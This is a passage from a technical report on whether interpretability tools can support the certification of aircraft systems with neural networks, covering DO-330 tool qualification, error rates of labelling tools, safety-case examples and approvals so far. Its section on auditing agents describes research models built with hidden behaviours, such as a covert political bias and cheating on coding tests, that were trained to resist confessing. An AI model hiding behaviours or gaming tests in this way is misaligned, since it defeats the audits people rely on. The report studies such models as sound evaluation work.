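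DO-178C has no objective for reviewing features, so the applicant would first have to agree with the authority on which check the tool replaces. For a car, if no later step would reveal a missed mechanism, the tool would be rated TI2 and TD3, which gives TCL3. The same tool could therefore fall into the least demanding class in aviation and the most demanding for cars.

TQL-5 has only 14 objectives and doesn't require the tool maker's records. But the user must test that the tool meets the project's needs, which here include the two error rates.

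### How often automated labels are right

In the best-known attempt at automated labelling, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They scored each label by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activity on sample texts, then correlating the predictions with the actual activity. OpenAI reports that over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8 but that the vast majority scored poorly. GPT-4's labels were also worse than human-written ones. This matters for qualification because DO-178C, as quoted in LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, calls for confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the process the tool replaces.

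Even labels with high GPT-4 scores did badly in a stricter test. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels they counted as scoring at least 0.8. On average, a neuron responded to 64% of the examples that fitted its label (precision), and the label covered 50% of the examples the neuron responded to (recall). A neuron labelled "days of the week" did not respond to one instance of "Thursday" but did respond to a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Among the sampled labels, the GPT-4 score had a correlation of −0.1 with a combined measure of precision and recall, so a higher score did not indicate a better label.

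Huang and colleagues explain how a bad label can score well. The score used ten texts per neuron, five with the strongest activity and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that the five random texts expose the mistake is

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

If few of the images show snow, a runway tool scored this way would probably not reveal that a "runway edge" feature does not respond to edges under snow.

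They also used patching to test whether the labelled neurons had the effects their labels implied. On most tasks, patching neurons chosen by label changed the model's answers no more than patching neurons chosen at random.

Many labels are too vague to test. More than 30% contain "related to", and it is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food. In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Tan (2026) separates whether a check is sound from whether what it checks captures the original requirement. For a label such as "runway edge", an engineer would have to list scenes that should and should not activate the feature, and a second person would have to judge whether the list captures the label's meaning.

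Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, are newer tools with some of the same problems. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, report that these oracles hallucinate and give vague answers, and that better training improved their capabilities only marginally. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) finds that an oracle's confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones with an AUROC above 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. A reviewer could use this confidence to decide which answers to check first, but would still have to check the rest.

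### Agents that search for hidden behaviour

Research on auditing agents gives a better idea of how often a search misses something. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the behaviour was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which generated varied openings for the model to continue and did not examine its internals.

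Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they helped with some behaviours. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8. In another case, the autoencoder's features clearly pointed to programming competitions, but the agent asked generic questions and missed that the model was cheating on coding tests. An applicant should therefore test the whole process, including the person or agent who interprets the tool's output.

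### Testing a tool without an answer key

Engineers can test a conventional code checker on programs with known faults. Nobody has a full list of the mechanisms in a trained network, so researchers often compare an interpretability tool's results with published explanations by experts.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows why testing an interpretability agent against experts' published answers is unreliable. The agent seemed to do about as well as the experts on six published circuit analyses, but the language model behind it, Claude Opus 4.1, had memorised at least one of the published answers. The experts' answers were also open to doubt. Experts had labelled one component a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the preceding piece of text, but across 150 texts that piece received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

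A partial remedy is to test the tools on networks built to have known mechanisms. Tracr, released in 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the researcher knows exactly what the network computes. InterpBench, from 2024, contains transformers trained to follow specified circuits, which makes their weights more like those of ordinary networks than Tracr's are.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compares interpretability methods on four tasks and five models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports a competition based on MIB, explains that circuits of various sizes earn points for faithfulness, and a feature earns points if changing it alters the model's behaviour as expected. On MIB, sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons, while a method trained to find a specified variable did best. The competition's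 entries brought substantial improvements, but neither kind of score reflects mechanisms that every method missed.

For the runway display, the applicant could train copies of its own network with planted cues, much as Adebayo and colleagues did with tags on X-rays. The people running the tool should not know what the cues are. Some copies should have no planted cue, to show how often the tool raises a false alarm.

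### What finding all 100 proves

Suppose the applicant plants 100 mechanisms and the tool finds every one. If the tool misses each mechanism with probability m, it has a probability of (1 − m)¹⁰⁰ of finding them all. The highest miss rate compatible with this result at 95% confidence is given by

(1 − m)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

Tan gives 3/n as a shortcut for the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate after n independent trials without a failure. If a tool misses nothing in 100 trials, the limit on its miss rate is 3%. At that rate, it would leave about six mechanisms undiscovered in a network with 200 similar ones. A single miss in the 100 trials would raise the limit to 4.7%.

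The trials must also be independent. If the 100 mechanisms are ten variations on each of ten designs, and the tool always finds either all or none of the variations on a design, the 100 trials count as only ten. The limit is then 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%.

The result applies only to mechanisms like those planted, and two studies suggest that this is a serious restriction. Sheshadri and colleagues found that success depended heavily on how they had trained the models. Across their tools, the agent's average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The average was 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations and been trained more strongly against confessing.

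*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, a model misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The researchers asked an AI agent to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour, and gave it one of three tools that read the model's internal activity. All three tools had helped to find planted behaviours in earlier work, but none improved the agent's predictions.

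Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour often shows up as a concept that is absent from the input, which makes it easy to notice. The cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually something in the input. The tools' descriptions often included both the cause and the behaviour but almost never the connection between them. The hangar's shadow would be this kind of cause, because it is in the picture with the runway. In the study, the agent could not intervene on the model, but an applicant could remove the shadow and measure the effect.

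### Qualifying a checker instead

An applicant may be able to avoid qualifying the language model by qualifying a separate program that checks its output. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) studied this approach for model checkers, complex programs that prove properties of software. The model checker outputs a proof, and developers qualify the program that checks the proof instead of the model checker.

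For the labelling tool, the checker could be a conventional program that shows the network the scenes on the approved list and records whether each feature responds as expected from its label. The language model would only propose labels, and wrong ones would fail the test. According to Pothon, developers who check an unqualified tool with a qualified one must consider whether the checker covers every objective that applies to the output, and whether one error could affect both tools. The checker can catch wrong labels, but it cannot find mechanisms that were missed.

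A second language model would be a weak substitute for this checker. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models that found their errors were substantially correlated, including among larger and more accurate models from different providers. Pothon also warns that using two dissimilar tools usually does not replace qualification, because developers must still assess whether each tool needs it.

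### New versions and results that vary

Under DO-330, developers can reuse a qualified tool if its version, use and environment are unchanged and the new project needs no higher qualification level. If they change the tool, they must analyse the impact and repeat any affected verification. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a software verifier still under development, notes that each release that changes the tool's capabilities may need requalification.

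A labelling tool that uses a language model over the internet is harder to control, because the provider may update or withdraw the model. Tan's 3/n limit holds only for a fixed configuration, so the applicant would have to repeat the test with planted mechanisms after a change to the model or even the prompt. It would be safer to use a model with downloadable weights and archive a copy with the other certification records.

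The results may also differ between runs of the same version. Haklay and colleagues saw substantial variation, even though they averaged their results over repeated analyses. Fixing the random seed helps a reviewer reproduce a result, but the reviewer will reproduce any mistakes too.

The applicant could instead run the tool several times and combine the lists. If each run has an independent 50% chance of finding a mechanism, the chance that at least one of five runs finds it is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. The agent's success rate on the AI-regulation model without extra tools was 1 in 16, and at that rate reaching 95% would take 47 runs. Repetition does not help if the tool can never find the mechanism. Each extra run can also add false leads, so the applicant should fix the number of runs in advance and qualify the whole procedure.

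## Writing and reviewing the safety argument

Interpretability evidence can support a narrow claim in a safety case, such as that a network's outputs depended mainly on the runway in the conditions tested, but not the claim that the network implements a requirement. Certification studies that do not trace anything into the weights rely on redundant networks, planned testing or statistics. So far, the approved aircraft functions with learned components only advise the crew.

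### One claim, written twice

In a safety case, an argument explains why the evidence makes a claim believable. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that would undermine the claim. In early work by Daedalean and EASA, a network for detecting aircraft misclassified a traffic cone as a helicopter. According to Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project*, the training images showed the Robinson R66, whose rotor pylon has a similar triangular shape. The error is a defeater for the claim that the network recognises helicopters, and high scores on photographs of aircraft would not have revealed it.

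Suppose a network has to locate the four corners of a runway in a camera image. Requirement R says that each corner must be within two pixels of its true position throughout the ODD. With invented details, an applicant might write:

```
CLAIM     The network implements requirement R.
ARGUMENT  It finds the corners by looking at the runway.
EVIDENCE  Ten heat maps highlight the runway.
          Runway features make up 82% of the reliance score.
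DOUBTS    None recorded.
```

The argument fails even if the evidence is sound, because a network can depend entirely on the runway and still place every corner 20 pixels off. The evidence is also weak, since some heat maps barely depend on the network's weights and a high reliance score can come from how the features were sorted.

The applicant could defend this version:

```
CLAIM     On the tested conditions, the network's outputs depend
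          mainly on runway structure.
          Conditions: day or dusk, dry or wet, near or far, with
          300 rendered scenes for each of the 8 combinations.
          "Mainly": corners follow the runway to within 1 pixel,
          and background changes move them by 1 pixel at most.
ARGUMENT  If the network relied on the background, changing the
          background would move the corners.
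EVIDENCE  Engineers shifted the runway in every scene.
          They changed the hangar, shadows, grass and sky.
          They suppressed the features labelled "background".
          All results stayed within the 1-pixel limits.
DOUBTS    Two background cues may back each other up.
            ANSWERED: engineers also changed all four together.
          The network may use something that nobody changed.
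            OPEN
          Real images may differ from rendered ones.
            OPEN until the flight tests
          Retraining may change the result.
            ANSWERED: engineers repeat the tests each time.
```

With no failures in 300 independent scenes, the applicant can say with 95% confidence that the claim fails on at most about 1% of similar scenes in that combination of conditions. The applicant needs separate test results for accuracy, which the claim doesn't cover. But the claim gives a reason to expect those results to hold at an airport with different hangars, which is hard to establish by testing alone.

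The internal features may be most useful for finding doubts. If an unexplained feature becomes active only at dusk, engineers have something new to investigate. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a more systematic method by Schnitzer and colleagues, which turns each item on a list of known concerns about AI into a testable requirement. They tried it on a driverless regional train, for concerns including wrong labels and differences between synthetic and real data. Several concerns still have no generally accepted measure, and some judgments depend on experts.

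### Five kinds of evidence against the five uses

| Use of traceability | Post-hoc explanation | Internal features | Proofs | Data tracing | Runtime monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every requirement is implemented | No | Partly, for single simple functions | Yes, for properties engineers can state exactly | No, shows only that matching data exist | No |
| Nothing lacks a requirement | No | No, too much stays unexplained | Only with a complete specification | No | No, but can limit the harm |
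| Tests are sufficient | No, but can suggest tests | No, but can suggest tests | Can replace tests of the proved property | Partly, shows gaps in declared conditions | No, but can reveal untested conditions |
| Where a fault or change has its effect | Weak, gives leads to test | Partly, by removing features | Partly, can limit changes in output | Partly, finds affected data | Shows when, not where |
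| Independent review | Only if the reviewer runs the method | Partly, if labels are testable | Yes, if the reviewer trusts the verifier | Yes, for the data | Yes, for the monitor itself |

No method in the table can show that everything in a camera network traces to a requirement, but an applicant can aim to show that anything the specification does not require has no unacceptable effect. This weaker property is innocuity, one of three required by the Overarching Properties, a general framework for approving aircraft systems. The other two are intent (the specified behaviour is what people need) and correctness (the system behaves as specified in foreseeable conditions). Paul and colleagues base their assurance of the runway alignment system on this framework. To show innocuity, an applicant need not find every unintended function in the network, and a second system that catches the network's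 errors can help.

### Level C with two networks and a comparison

*Runway Sign Classifier*, a study hosted by NASA, takes this approach with a system that reads airport signs. The system could trigger a cockpit warning or automatic braking if an aircraft were about to cross a holding position without permission. The study's subtitle calls the system "DAL C certifiable", where DAL stands for design assurance level.

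Two networks detect signs in the same camera image. They have different designs, developers and programming languages, and their training images come from different flight simulators. A safety monitor compares their results and marks the output invalid if they differ on the sign's type or position. The study uses this arrangement to justify lowering each network to level D while keeping the whole system at level C.

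To compare positions, the monitor divides the area that the two networks' boxes share by the total area they cover. The boxes agree if the result is at least 0.32, a threshold chosen to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. If two boxes have the same size and one sits half a width to the side of the other, the result is

(1 − 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.33

so the monitor accepts them. The threshold reflects how often the system should give an answer, and the study does not derive it from how large an error would be dangerous. It also reports a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.54 for these overlap scores. That is impossible for scores between 0 and 1, since the standard deviation could be at most 0.47 with that mean. A reviewer would need to see the data behind the threshold.

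Of the 23 objectives the study analyses, it counts 14 as met directly, four as covered by testing the model instead of the final code, and five as justified by the architecture. However, its detailed table lists only four as justified by the architecture: identifying derived requirements, tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones, and two kinds of test coverage. Using two networks reduces the harm if one does something that no requirement asks for, provided that the other does not make the same mistake, but it does not supply the missing trace links. The study reports how closely the networks' boxes overlap but not how often both networks are wrong together.

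The study therefore shows how an applicant could argue for level C, using simulated images, but it is not an approval. EASA's Issue 02, published later, rules out lowering the assurance level of items within a learned component, so the argument would probably need changes in Europe. Fully autonomous taxiing would need level A or B, and the study leaves that version of the argument to future work.

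### Landing guidance tested against a process

*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, a research report by the FAA and Daedalean, examines a network that guides small aircraft to a runway. *Runway Sign Classifier* describes the report as a practical assessment of the W-shaped process for learning assurance. The work did not produce a certification standard, and a successful trial of the process does not mean the system is approved.

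Daedalean's Bas Gouverneur told Scerri at the 2025 Paris air show that the company had developed a certification method with EASA and the FAA. This is the applicant's own account, and a reviewer would still need to see what evidence the method requires.

### A certificate based on sampling

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose certifying networks without looking inside them at all. An authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of disturbances that the network must tolerate, such as glare or sensor noise. The developer then:

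1. Takes a random sample of images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Disturbs each image many times and records the highest confidence the network gives to a wrong answer.
3. Checks whether these values follow a normal distribution, if necessary after a transformation, and uses the distribution to estimate how often a disturbance would cause a failure.
4. Averages the estimates over all images and adds a margin for sampling error.

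The network passes if the result is at most δ. A reviewer can repeat the whole procedure, including after an update, without access to the weights. In an earlier test on small collision-avoidance networks, the estimates were within 1% of the exact values and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours.

Levy and Perl illustrate the method with an emergency braking system and a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, but report no measured failure rate for it. Their formula for the margin, Hoeffding's inequality, shows how hard that target would be to reach. For a margin t at 99% confidence, the number of images is

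n = ln(100) / (2t²)

A margin of 1% requires about 23,000 images, while a margin of 10⁻⁹ requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, which would take about 73,000 years at a million images a second. Even that figure treats the hourly target as if it applied to a single image. The estimate for each image also depends on the normal distribution holding about six standard deviations from the mean, where a practical sample would contain no values to test that assumption.

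The sample in step 1 contains only images that the network classifies correctly, so a pedestrian it misses in an undisturbed image does not count as a failure. An applicant would have to report these misses separately. Levy and Perl also exclude explainability and behaviour outside the declared range of disturbances, so their certificate could not replace any trace link. It is most useful as repeatable evidence of robustness at modest failure rates.

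### Approvals by late 2026

The FAA has approved the Collins Aerospace network at level D, and Brazil's aviation authority, ANAC (2025), adopted a special condition on 11 December 2025 for the use of AI in Embraer's Runway Overrun Awareness and Alerting System (ROAAS). A special condition sets requirements for a feature that the existing rules do not adequately cover. This one applies to the system on the EMB-550 business jet and the ERJ 190-300 and -400, which Embraer sells as E2 airliners.

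ROAAS warns pilots if the aircraft may not be able to stop on the runway, but it cannot intervene in the controls. ANAC says the system uses frozen multilayer perceptrons (simple layered networks) because they calculate quickly and need little memory. EASA approved ROAAS for the E2 family in July 2026, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026). The article lists speed, weight, flap setting, braking capability and runway condition among the system's inputs.

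Neither that article nor AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer's E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) mentions a neural network, so the link between EASA's approval and a learned component depends on ANAC's description of the same system. ANAC does not say in its announcement what evidence it accepted. With named inputs like these, engineers could compare the network's answers with a conventional calculation of stopping distance, but saying that Embraer did so would be a guess. AVweb's *Praetor 600E Receives Triple Certification* reports that ANAC, EASA and the FAA have approved the Praetor 600E business jet, which also has ROAAS, but it does not mention a network either.

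Neither the Collins function nor ROAAS interprets camera images, so they set little precedent for a runway detector. Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, reported that Daedalean hoped to have its camera-based traffic detector certified by early 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, named traffic detection as a likely early application after runway overrun alerts. An applicant cannot cite these forecasts as approvals.

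For now, approvals proceed case by case. EASA says it already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA's proposed AI rules were still awaiting responses to public comments in September. A speaker on an industry panel, quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, favours verifying each feature "by its behavior and its effect on system safety", however engineers implement it. This is a reasonable basis for approving an advisory function with a pilot in charge, but a weaker one where failure could be catastrophic, because nobody can observe enough behaviour.

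Reviewers should also check what an applicant means by "traceable". Ryan describes a cockpit assistant whose maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, intends its reasoning to be traceable by the crew. That could help pilots judge its advice, but it does not link a requirement to the implementation.

### Questions for the applicant, in order

A reviewer can ask these questions when an applicant offers interpretability evidence. If the applicant gives an answer like the one after "Stop", the reviewer should stop reviewing that evidence until the applicant has something better. The application need not end there, because it may have enough support without that evidence.

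1. What exactly do you claim, and which requirement does it help to satisfy? *Stop:* "It shows that we understand the network."
2. Did you analyse the exact version that will fly? *Stop:* "No, but the new version is just as accurate."
3. Who chose the test conditions, and how much of the ODD do they cover? *Stop:* "We picked representative images after seeing the results."
4. What result would have proved you wrong, and did you write it down beforehand? *Stop:* "All the explanations looked sensible."
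5. What happened when you changed the part of the scene or network that the explanation identifies as important? *Stop:* "We only observed the network."
6. Does the method give a different answer for a network with random weights, and does it find faults that you planted? *Stop:* "It is a widely used method, so we didn't check."
7. What does the explanation leave out, and in which conditions is it worst? *Stop:* "It covers 90% on average."
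8. Which test or review does this evidence replace, and have you qualified the tool for that use? *Stop:* "We dropped some tests, but the tool is only advisory."
9. If the claim is false, what protects the aircraft? *Stop:* "The explanation shows that the network cannot fail that way."
10. What change to the network, the data or the ODD would make you repeat the analysis? *Stop:* "None, because we have already explained the network."
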